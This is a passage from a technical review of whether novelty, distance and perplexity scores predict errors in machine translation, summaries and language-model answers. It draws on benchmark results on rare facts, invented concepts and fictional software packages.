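| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 | 0.098 | 0.227 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 | −0.071 | 0.222 |

The model translated the legal texts better than any other source, although they came from a separate collection and were therefore out-of-distribution by the usual definition. They also tended to have lower novelty scores than the held-out familiar sentences (AUROC 0.389). In the samples compared, 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, against 45.4% for the held-out familiar text. The low novelty scores were therefore accurate, and the label "foreign" was misleading. A translation office that sent all legal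 work to a reviewer because the field was new would have been checking the model's best translations.

The news from 2014 had clearly higher novelty than the held-out sentences, yet the model translated it better, which is evidence against the novelty score as a predictor of translation quality. Two other news sets had even higher novelty, with AUROCs around 0.86, and the model translated them almost exactly as well as the familiar text.

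*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) tested the effect of withholding translations of unfamiliar text. The threshold was set so that at least 80% of familiar sentences would pass. Quality was measured with BLEU, which scores a translation up to 100 by how closely its short runs of words match a reference translation. When the unfamiliar text came from a different field, such as medicine, its translations were only slightly worse than the familiar ones, scoring 43.3 against 46.9. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance, a measure of unfamiliarity, removed 62.7% of this text but lowered the average score of all remaining translations by 0.7 points.

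The same filter helped when the unfamiliar text was in a different language. For example, a model built to translate Spanish into English returned one Catalan sentence unchanged. Translations of such text averaged only 18.3 in quality, and filtering by distance raised the overall average by 5.2 points. Unfamiliarity was a useful warning here because the change of language that made the text unfamiliar also made the model unable to translate it. Still, filtering by the model's confidence in its own output did better in both settings, with gains of 4.7 and 9.6 points.

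### Perplexity loses its value on unfamiliar text

Unlike novelty, which is weaker on familiar texts, perplexity is weaker on unfamiliar ones. For summaries, its correlation with the ratings was highest on BBC articles and fell steadily as the sources became less familiar, to 0.068 on chats. It fell less sharply for translations, from 0.309 on familiar sentences to about 0.22 on the medical texts, the computing texts, the subtitles and the Koran, but it was 0.341 on noisy Reddit comments. Darrin and colleagues saw a similar decline with a closely related score, whose correlation with BLEU was 0.28 on familiar text and 0.06 on unfamiliar text.

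Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of uncertainty each score reflects. Perplexity rises when several continuations seem plausible, for example because the text is ambiguous. But a model that has seen too little similar text can assign high probabilities to a bad output, and novelty is meant to detect such cases.

The two scores should therefore work better together, and the researchers tried two simple ways of combining them. First, they replaced each score with its percentile rank and added the ranks, so a summary that is more novel than 90% of the others and has higher perplexity than 40% of them gets 130. Second, they fitted a linear regression on a tenth of the data, using an automatic measure of quality, to decide how much weight to give each score. On the pooled summaries, adding the ranks of perplexity and output novelty gave a τ of 0.415 and the regression gave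 0.422, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone and 0.385 for output novelty alone. For translations, the best combination reached 0.361, compared with 0.286 for perplexity alone.

The gain came from the mixed and unfamiliar texts. On BBC articles, the rank sum had a τ of 0.250 and the regression 0.235, both slightly below the 0.256 of perplexity alone. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, they had 0.350 and 0.402, about twice the value for perplexity alone. Adding novelty can also weaken the correlation with quality within an unfamiliar source. For translations of the computing texts, adding input novelty to perplexity lowered the correlation from 0.225 to 0.154.

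The rank sum rejected summaries in an order that fits this pattern. As the researchers removed the worst-scoring summaries, those of Reddit stories and chats went first, and almost all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries remained until about 30% of the total was gone. This improves the average, but a publisher that summarises only news would gain little from it.

### Newer translation models

These experiments used small models, and today's general-purpose models have trained on so much text that few of these sources would be unfamiliar to them. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) partly updates this evidence with human ratings from a 2024 translation contest whose entries included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. It tested whether properties of the source text could predict which texts each system translated badly. One property was how rare the words are in general text, which is a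 crude measure of novelty.

Averaged over systems and languages, word rarity had a correlation (τ) of −0.040 with difficulty, so it was useless for predicting it. Text length did better, at 0.121, and a model trained to predict difficulty reached 0.182. There was little variation in the ratings to predict, since the best system for each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100.

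Any score of the source text is also limited in what it can achieve. Even an ideal score, built from the human ratings themselves, reached only 0.224 when it had to give each text the same value for every system and language. Much of the variation in quality must therefore come from the particular system, the target language or chance differences in the ratings, which no measure of the source text's unfamiliarity can capture. A score of the output could in principle do better. However, in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) later tested relative Mahalanobis distance on larger language models and found that it was mostly no better than random rejection.

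## Distance scores applied to language-model answers

Ren and colleagues knew which BBC articles they had used to train their summariser, so they could measure how far a new text was from those articles. Outsiders can't do this with most general-purpose language models, because developers rarely publish their training text. Vazhentsev and colleagues add that publishing it would not solve the problem, because the collection is enormous and a model may do badly on some of the tasks it contains. An answer could therefore closely resemble the training text and still be wrong.

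Researchers therefore need a substitute reference set, and they often use the model's answers to other questions from the same task. In a medical task, for example, an answer then counts as unfamiliar if it differs from the model's other answers, even if the training data contain thousands of similar texts.

### Recognising unfamiliar problems without finding wrong answers

One way around the problem is to fine-tune a model on a small, known set of examples and measure distance from those. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, training Llama 2 7B on 360 arithmetic word problems. They then gave the model harder problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. Mahalanobis distance separated these from new arithmetic problems with an AUROC of 0.76 when measured on the question and 0.75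 when measured on the answer. On other collections of word problems, which were more like the training set, the values fell to 0.60 and 0.445.

An answer's distance score performs poorly partly because mathematical answers look alike. The sum 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 are very different problems, but the answer to both is 4. In the mathematical answers the researchers examined, about 99% of tokens repeated one that had already occurred, compared with about two thirds in translations.

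Wang and colleagues therefore built a score from how an answer's distance changes between one layer of the network and the next. In the later layers, these changes became small on familiar problems but stayed large on unfamiliar ones. The score detected the harder unfamiliar problems with an AUROC of 0.99 and the similar ones with 0.93. Yet it was only weakly correlated with correctness. Its Kendall's τ was about 0.16 in both cases, and the two ordinary distances had 0.08 or less. These correlations are rough, because τ cannot reach 1 when every answer is simply right or wrong, and the models solved few of the problems.

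### Forty-six scores on four kinds of false answer

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far, covering 46 scores and four tasks. In one task, the model summarised a text or answered questions from it, and human readers marked any statement that the text did not support. In two others, it answered questions about Wikipedia topics from memory, either briefly or at length. In the last, it was asked about things that do not exist, and an answer counted as wrong if it treated them as real. Three models did all four tasks, giving 12 combinations of task and model.

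Three of the 46 scores were based on distance. Two were Mahalanobis distance and its relative version, which subtracts the distance to general web text. The third, robust density estimation, is a variant that reduces the influence of outliers in the reference set. For each task, the reference set came from 1,000 training examples of the same task. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations, and robust density estimation was among the five worst in 7.

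The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong answers, averaged over the three models, with some simpler scores for comparison.

| Score | Answers from a given text | Short answers from memory | Long answers from memory | Things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
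| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability measures, at each word, how much of the model's probability went to alternatives that agree with what it wrote rather than to ones that contradict it. It was one of the more consistent scores, but no score did well everywhere. On two tasks, counting the tokens in the answer worked about as well as any more elaborate score.

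Agnimo and colleagues suggest that the distance scores fail because a false answer comes from the same model as a true one and need not look unusual. If someone asks when a minor composer was born, the model may write "1847" or "1852", and the wrong year doesn't stand out from the other years the model has written.

That would explain an AUROC of about 0.5, as on the short answers, but not one of 0.27, which means wrong answers tended to be more familiar than correct ones. Answer length may be part of the reason. Averages over many tokens tend to vary less than averages over a few, which would place long answers nearer the centre of the cloud. Long answers also contained more errors on the first task. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with an unsupported statement rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth.

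A reviewer would need a set of answers already marked right or wrong to know whether to reverse the score and check the most familiar answers first. Reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.73 on the first task, higher than the average of any of the 46 scores, but the AUROC on short answers would still be 0.50.

The reference sets may also have been too small. Like Ren and colleagues, Agnimo and colleagues combined the percentile ranks of perplexity and distance, but they ranked each answer against the reference set. On all four tasks, the combined score had the same AUROC as perplexity alone to two decimal places. This would happen if almost every new answer had a larger distance score than all the reference answers, and so got the same top rank for distance. New answers can score that high when the shape of the reference cloud is estimated from only 1,000 points and the models' vectors have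 4,000 or more dimensions.

The models were Llama 2 in two sizes and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. The researchers chose them because human markings for the first task exist only for the answers of a few older models. Between 57% and 96% of the models' answers were wrong, depending on the task and the model. These high error rates limit what we can conclude about better models and may also explain some of the values below 0.5.

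### Familiar answers are not the same as correct answers

If a model is usually wrong, a reference set made from its own answers consists mostly of wrong answers. An invented example shows how this affects the distance. Each answer's vector is a single number, right answers cluster around 0 and wrong ones around 4, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1. If a share $q$ of the reference answers is wrong, the reference set has a mean of $4q$ and a variance of $1 + 16q(1-q)$. The squared distances of a typical right answer, at 0, and a typical wrong answer, at 4, are then as follows.

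| Wrong answers in the reference set | Squared distance of a typical right answer | Squared distance of a typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The distance between the right and wrong answers is the same in every row. When the reference set contains only right answers, the wrong ones are easy to identify by their distance from it. When half of the reference answers are wrong, distance is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and when 80% are wrong, the right answers look unfamiliar.

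Distance from familiar answers agrees with distance from correct answers only if nearly all of the familiar answers are correct. A customer-service model might have told hundreds of people that they have 60 days to return a product, when the limit is 30. Another reply of "60 days" would be close to its past replies. It would be further from correct replies, provided that the model's internal vectors reflect the difference between the two numbers.

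That condition matters because even a reference set without errors won't help if right and wrong answers overlap completely, as with the composer's year of birth. In the invented example, they form separate clusters.

### Measuring distance from correct answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested how much a better reference set helps. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two small models from 2024, on eleven datasets of summaries and questions. They began with the ordinary method, which measures the distance of an answer's average vector. In most cases its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) was close to zero or negative, and taking the vectors from a different layer did not help.

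The exception was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, where the distances were informative, though no more so than the probability of the whole answer. One possible reason is that the model writes out its working, and an early mistake can change everything after it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the answer was often just a number.

The researchers then changed the method in several steps, first by measuring each token's distance separately and averaging the distances. Suppose the centre is at 0, the standard deviation is 1, and an answer has two tokens at 3 and −3. The ordinary method averages the tokens first, which gives 0, so the answer does not look unusual. The new method gives the answer a score of 9, because each token has a squared distance of 9. Measuring tokens separately did better than the ordinary method on every dataset except a collection of chat summaries,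 where the two performed similarly.

Next they removed the bad answers from the reference set. For questions with a definite answer, they kept only answers that matched it exactly. For most other tasks, they used AlignScore, a model that estimates how well one text supports another, and kept answers that scored above 0.3. This selection was essential to good results. It raised the PRR most, by 0.2 to 0.3, on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

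The choice of cut-off affects results on some tasks. On the medical questions, a cut-off of 0.3 gave better results than 0.1, which accepted wrong answers, or 0.8, which rejected correct ones.

Finally, the researchers trained a linear regression to predict an answer's quality from its distances at each layer of the network. The regression learns how to weight the layers, because the most useful one varies from task to task. The researchers used one part of the labelled data to fit the cloud and another to train the regression, so that they didn't test the distances on the same answers that define the cloud. They could also add the probability of the whole answer as an input.

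The table shows the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B with the relative version of the distance. For the last column, the researchers trained the method only on other tasks.

| Questions | Probability alone | Distances with regression | Both | Both, trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | – |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Medicine (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
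| Science (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | – |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

The repaired distances beat probability on medicine, mathematics and multiple choice, and adding them to probability improved the result on every task in the table except science. The improvement was very small on trivia, which fits the idea that a wrong name or date looks much like a right one.

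But the repaired score no longer measures novelty in the usual sense. Its reference set consists of correct answers, so an answer that resembles hundreds of earlier mistakes can still get a high score. The regression can also give the distances in some layers a negative weight, so an answer may get a low score partly because it is far from the reference set in those layers.

The method also requires someone to label past answers as correct or incorrect before the score can flag new ones. A team that turns to a novelty score because it can't check every output may start with few labels. But on most of the datasets, 200 to 500 labelled examples gave results only slightly worse than 2,000 to 5,000, so a team that reviews the same kind of output every week could collect enough. Computing the score added 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that generate several answers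 and compare them added at least 315%.

### New kinds of question

Labels from one task are less useful on another. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this by leaving out one dataset at a time and training a method that combines distances with probability on 400 examples from each of the others. On medical questions, the method's PRR fell from 0.575 to 0.304, below the 0.356 of probability alone. On questions about misconceptions, it fell from 0.353 to 0.122, less than half the value for probability alone.

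The PRR did not fall on every task. It rose slightly on science, and on multiple choice it remained far above that of probability alone, even though none of the other tasks had that format. A different way of combining the two scores was more robust on unseen tasks. Its PRR was 0.770 on multiple choice, 0.355 on medicine and 0.283 on misconceptions. The last two values are almost identical to those for probability alone, so the distances made almost no difference on those tasks.

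This kind of loss is to be expected. If every known correct answer is about medicine, good and bad answers about contract law will both be far from all of them. The score works best on tasks for which people have already checked many answers, and is least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where a reviewer would most want help.

### Nearness to a decision boundary

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) got better results with out-of-distribution methods in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. They adapted two detectors of unfamiliar images to language models and used them to find wrong answers, mainly on reasoning questions. Neither detector needs labels or a second answer, and both did better than perplexity on most tests.

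Applying distance scores to a language model means treating each step of writing as a classification. The model chooses one of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, much as an image classifier chooses one of perhaps a thousand labels. In both models, the last layer holds a list of weights for each option. It multiplies each list, entry by entry, by the vector $z$ that the rest of the network produces, and adds up the results. The option with the highest total is the model's first choice.

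The detector called fDBD measures how far $z$ would have to move before another token became the first choice. If $w_1$ holds the weights of the first choice and $w_c$ those of an alternative, and if the model adds no constants to the totals, the distance is

$$d_c(z) = \frac{(w_1 - w_c)^\top z}{\lVert w_1 - w_c \rVert}.$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). For $z$ = (5, 4) the totals are 5 and 4, so the first token leads by 1, and the distance to the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For $z$ = (5, 0) the lead is 5 and the distance is about 3.54. The detector divides each distance by how far $z$ is from a central point, then averages the results over the leading alternatives and over all the steps of the answer. An answer with a low average is suspect. The other detector, NCI, measures how closely the direction of $z$ matches the weights of the first choice.

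The table shows the AUROC for finding wrong answers. CSQA consists of multiple-choice questions about common sense, and AQuA of multiple-choice questions in algebra.

| Model | Questions | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | CSQA | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| | AQuA | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CSQA | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
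| | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Qwen 3 32B | CSQA | 0.584 | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| | GSM8K | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| | AQuA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.654 |

The boundary detector did better than perplexity in all nine tests. On TruthfulQA, with the smallest model, its AUROC was 0.678, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions, whose answers are often only a few tokens long. Perplexity was not always the strongest alternative. For the smallest model on CSQA, a score based on the largest probability at each step reached 0.660, about the same as NCI. Small differences on AQuA mean little because the test has only 254 questions.

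The two detectors mostly seem to measure indecision rather than novelty, which would make these results poor evidence that novelty is a sign of error. When a vector is close to a boundary, two tokens have almost equal totals. This can happen with a very ordinary question that has two defensible answers, and it may not happen with a strange input, such as the aeroplane that a network trained on cats and dogs labels with high confidence.

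Only the central point could have introduced a comparison with familiar data into the method. In the original image detectors, it is the average of the training vectors. Liu and colleagues had no access to their language models' training data, so they calculated a point where all tokens have totals as nearly equal as possible. For the Llama model, this point is zero. They also tried using an average from a set of familiar examples, the CSQA training questions, but this lowered the AUROC of NCI from 0.661 to 0.628, slightly below perplexity.

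Indecision and novelty can occur together, as in the drift towards a fixed guess that Kang, Setlur and colleagues found. Some of the wrong answers that fDBD detects may therefore be to unfamiliar questions. To find out how, one would have to compare familiar and unfamiliar questions that the model answers equally well and see whether the score still differs between them. Liu and colleagues tested only whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

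A score can detect errors well without measuring novelty, as confidence does in image classifiers. The success of fDBD is therefore not evidence for checking unfamiliar outputs.

### Larger and closed models

Qwen 3 32B is the largest model in any of these tests, and it is far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so it is hard to predict how distance scores would perform on those. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reference set made from its own answers would contain few errors, and the invented example suggests that distance from familiar answers would then be close to distance from correct ones. But the remaining errors may be the ones that look most like correct answers, and no choice of reference set would fix that.

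Most users of the leading models could not run the test, because all of these scores require the vectors inside the model. Companies that sell access to a closed model generally return only its text, sometimes with probabilities. A user can instead pass the text through a separate embedding model, which turns text into a vector, and measure distances using those vectors.

Wang and colleagues applied distance scores to mathematics and found that the distances often did not match what a mathematician would call similar. For example, the simple sum "8-0+9=?" had a similarity of 0.65 to "2+3+4=?", while the algebra problem "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?" had a similarity of 0.83. When they used one branch of mathematics as the reference set and tried to detect problems from another, the AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 across pairs of branches and was close to chance in nearly half of them.

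## Questions about rare facts and things that do not exist

Distance scores on answers did poorly partly because right and wrong answers to a factual question look alike. Questions vary much more than answers in how familiar they are. Many web pages mention where Dante was born, but perhaps only one gives the birthplace of a minor local politician. The best evidence that unfamiliarity is a sign of error comes from measuring how familiar the question is instead of the answer.

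### Rare facts in older models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested several early models whose training data was public and counted the training documents relevant to each trivia question. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models at the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents contained enough information to give the answer when the researchers read one for each of 300 questions.

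Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing these documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions that had many of them, but made little difference on questions that had few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway.

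A reviewer could not use this count to find errors, because counting the documents about Dante and Florence requires knowing that the answer is Florence. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead measured how often people view the Wikipedia page of a question's subject, which can be done without knowing the answer. For the strongest version of GPT-3 they tested, the correlation between popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.4. GPT-3 got 35% of their 14,000 questions right, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

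The error rate was therefore 81% on the least popular questions and about 59% on the rest. But the least popular questions account for only about 3,240 of the roughly 9,100 errors (36%), so most of the errors were on more familiar questions.

A subject's popularity was still useful for deciding when to look up an answer. Mallen and colleagues had models retrieve a Wikipedia passage only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold. This improved accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3. Retrieving a passage for every question was less effective for large models, because the passage sometimes led to wrong answers about popular subjects that the models could answer correctly without it.

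A model may not know an obscure fact about a famous subject, so the subject's popularity can be a misleading measure of familiarity. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of training documents mentioning the subject did not correlate with accuracy when fewer than five of them also contained the answer. A question about Dante's landlord would seem familiar if judged by Dante's popularity, although the model may have read nothing about the landlord.

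### How much of the gap remains

Models have improved at recalling rare facts far more quickly than early research suggested. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest one had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the three strongest models recalled at least one verified answer for all but 2.19% to 2.65% of little-known facts. However, their answers were often incomplete when sources gave several different accounts of a fact.

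Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied why rare facts are still harder for models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four short questions, in this case two about where Oasis played its first show and two about which band played its first show there. To pass, the model had to answer each question correctly more than half the time.

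Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. When it reasoned before answering, these figures rose to 95.9% and 83.4%. Most of the remaining difficulty with rare facts therefore seems to be recalling them, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia.

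The gap is also large in longer answers. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked GPT-5 to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and used a small model to check each statement against Wikipedia. Depending on the topic, Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of statements about the most viewed subjects and 50% to 63% about the least viewed.

The checking method may exaggerate this gap, because a true statement counts as unsupported if a short article leaves it out. When the researchers added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, the gap for rivers fell from 24 points to 13. But most of that change came from a lower score for popular rivers, which suggests the extra text made the checker less accurate. Comparing river lengths directly avoids both problems. GPT-5's root-mean-square error was 51 km for popular rivers and 99 km for rare ones, even though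 rare rivers are generally shorter.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered over 98% of the multiple-choice questions about popular subjects in *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026), but roughly 78% of those about little-known actors. When the questions described an actor instead of giving a name, its accuracy fell to 62% for little-known actors but was still 98.5% for famous ones.

In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 was more accurate about obscure subjects than popular ones. The paper reports the share of a model's statements that were correct for 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity. As popularity rose, GPT-5.4's share fell from 69% to 62%, while DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 37% to 48%. GPT-5.4 also covered less of what there was to know about the obscure subjects, so it may have avoided errors by leaving out what it was unsure of.

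The last column of the table divides the error rate on rare subjects by the error rate on popular ones.

| Model | Task | Correct, popular | Correct, rare | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B (2022) | Trivia | over 55% | 25% | over 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Recalling stored facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning | Recalling stored facts | 95.9% | 83.4% | 4.0 |
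| GPT-5 | Describing rivers | 74% | 50% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | Describing disasters | 88% | 63% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | Describing cars | 77% | 63% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multiple choice, actors | over 98% | 78% | over 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Describing varied subjects | 48% | 37% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Describing varied subjects | 62% | 69% | 0.8 |

The ratios are only roughly comparable because the tests define "popular" and "rare" differently. Still, they suggest that a rare subject can be a stronger sign of error in a better model. Reasoning narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's gap from 21 points to 12.5, but it removed a larger share of the errors on popular facts than on rare ones, so the ratio rose from 2.4 to 4.0. The ratio is more useful than the gap to a reviewer who can check only a few answers.

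Rarity should matter less when a model can look things up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models the right Wikipedia passage, the models were no longer less accurate on questions about rare facts. But a chatbot that searches the web has to find the right passage itself, and in their tests an ordinary search method did so slightly less often when the fact was rare.

### Birthdays and the facts that appear once

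*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to expect errors on rare facts. The argument concerns base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. If a type of fact follows no pattern, a base model's error rate on it should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

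Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text never gives that birthday. This suggests that about 20% of new birthday statements would also concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The model can only guess those birthdays, and a guess is right about once in 365 times, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

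The share of birthdays that appear once in the text matters because it estimates how many birthdays the text leaves out. The model may have memorised every birthday that appears once, so those are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The exact bound is slightly lower. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share that appears once, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With $s$ = 20%, $m$ = 364 and $N$ = 100 million, the bound is 18% minus $\delta$. With only a million examples, it would be less than 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a suitable algorithm can keep the error rate to about 20%, so for large collections the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

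The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each correct answer is random and tells the model nothing about the others.
- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. The researchers expect real text, which breaks both conditions, to produce more errors.
- Questions come up as often in use as they do in training.
- The model is roughly calibrated ($\delta$ is small). In particular, the statements it considers likely should make up about the same share of its own output as of the training text.

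A calibrated model can't avoid errors by always replying "I don't know", because it would then no longer imitate its training text. Base models are usually well calibrated because they are trained to imitate text. Further training can change that, so the bound doesn't apply to finished assistants. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep guessing partly because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

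Simulations support the general relationship but show how much the rate of false statements also depends on calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple language models on text in which they controlled the share of facts that appeared only once. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate could stay below the share because the models also became less well calibrated. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples worsened calibration further and, in some cases, halved the rate of false statements.

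The argument covers only one cause of error. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They point out that the bound would not explain why models invent references to books and articles. A real book or article usually appears in more than one place, so few references should appear only once.

### Invented concepts and fictional packages

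Something that does not exist is the extreme case of a rare subject. No ordinary answer about it can be right, as with an image from a new class, but a language model can say that it doesn't recognise the name. Tests with invented subjects measure how often models fail to say this.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 invented concepts by recombining parts of real ones. Examples include a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and a field called "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only names that never appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. The table shows how often models treated invented technical terms as real.

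| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 3% of the invented terms as real when asked directly, but it explained 35% of them. A reviewer could therefore catch many invented explanations by asking the model separately whether the thing exists. This would help less with invented events, places and works, because Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29% of those as real. The leading models of late 2026 may do better, but larger models did not always explain fewer invented terms in these tests. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of them, compared with 26% for the 8B model.

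Jung and Gonen found that how often models declined to answer about invented concepts was more closely related to how often they declined about rare real concepts than about common ones. They counted a real concept as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, the rate of declining for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts and 0.322 with the rate for common ones. Some of the models that declined most often on invented concepts also declined more often on real ones, so their caution prevented some correct answers.

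Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, ran a similar test on computer code. Programmers often use packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that they download by name from a public registry. The researchers asked 17 open-weight models to use packages that nobody had published, with names such as "dotenv-vault-lite". For fictional packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, the models wrote code as if the package existed in 94% of cases. They made the same mistake in only 14% of cases when the request misspelled the name of a real package.

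Part of this difference arises because the model can easily correct a typo and use the real package, whereas for a fictional package it has to detect that nothing by that name exists. The fabrication rate also varied by programming language, from 94% for npm packages to 33% for Java. On similar requests that the models could fulfil, only 5% of responses contained invented material.

Even the five largest models fabricated answers for 85% of the fictional npm and Rust packages, compared with 100% for the four smallest. MiniMax-M3, the best of the large models, fabricated answers for half. These errors can be dangerous because an attacker can register a package under a name that models tend to accept and wait for programmers to install it.

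### Ordinary answers to unfamiliar questions

The answers to these strange questions often look normal. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of settings and a security tip for "dotenv-vault-lite", as it might for a real package. About two thirds of the fabricated responses in the study by Dasu and colleagues contained no warning. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, each of which looked like an ordinary birthday.

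Braslavski and colleagues counted the distinct words in models' descriptions and found that the vocabulary was less varied for rare disasters and rivers than for popular ones, with almost no difference for cars. Apart from the names, the descriptions of rare disasters and rivers might therefore count as more familiar under a score based on unusual words.

It can matter a lot whether novelty is measured on the question or the answer. In an invented example, a model gives the birth years of 100 people and gets 16 of the 20 obscure people wrong and 4 of the 80 famous ones. The wrong years are spread over the same range as the right ones, so a novelty score on the answers has an AUROC of 0.5. A score based only on whether the person is obscure has an AUROC of 0.875, because it flags 16 of the 20 wrong answers and only 4 of the 80 right ones.

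A check of the output can still work if it covers the right detail and uses a complete reference set. Comparing package names with a list of all published packages would catch many fabrications before anyone ran the code. But in 18% of the fabrications involving things that do not exist, the models wrote code that used only real packages and wrongly claimed that it used the fictional one. Dasu and colleagues note that a registry check would miss these. It would also flag misspelled names in requests, but most of these unfamiliar names would be harmless because the models usually correct them.

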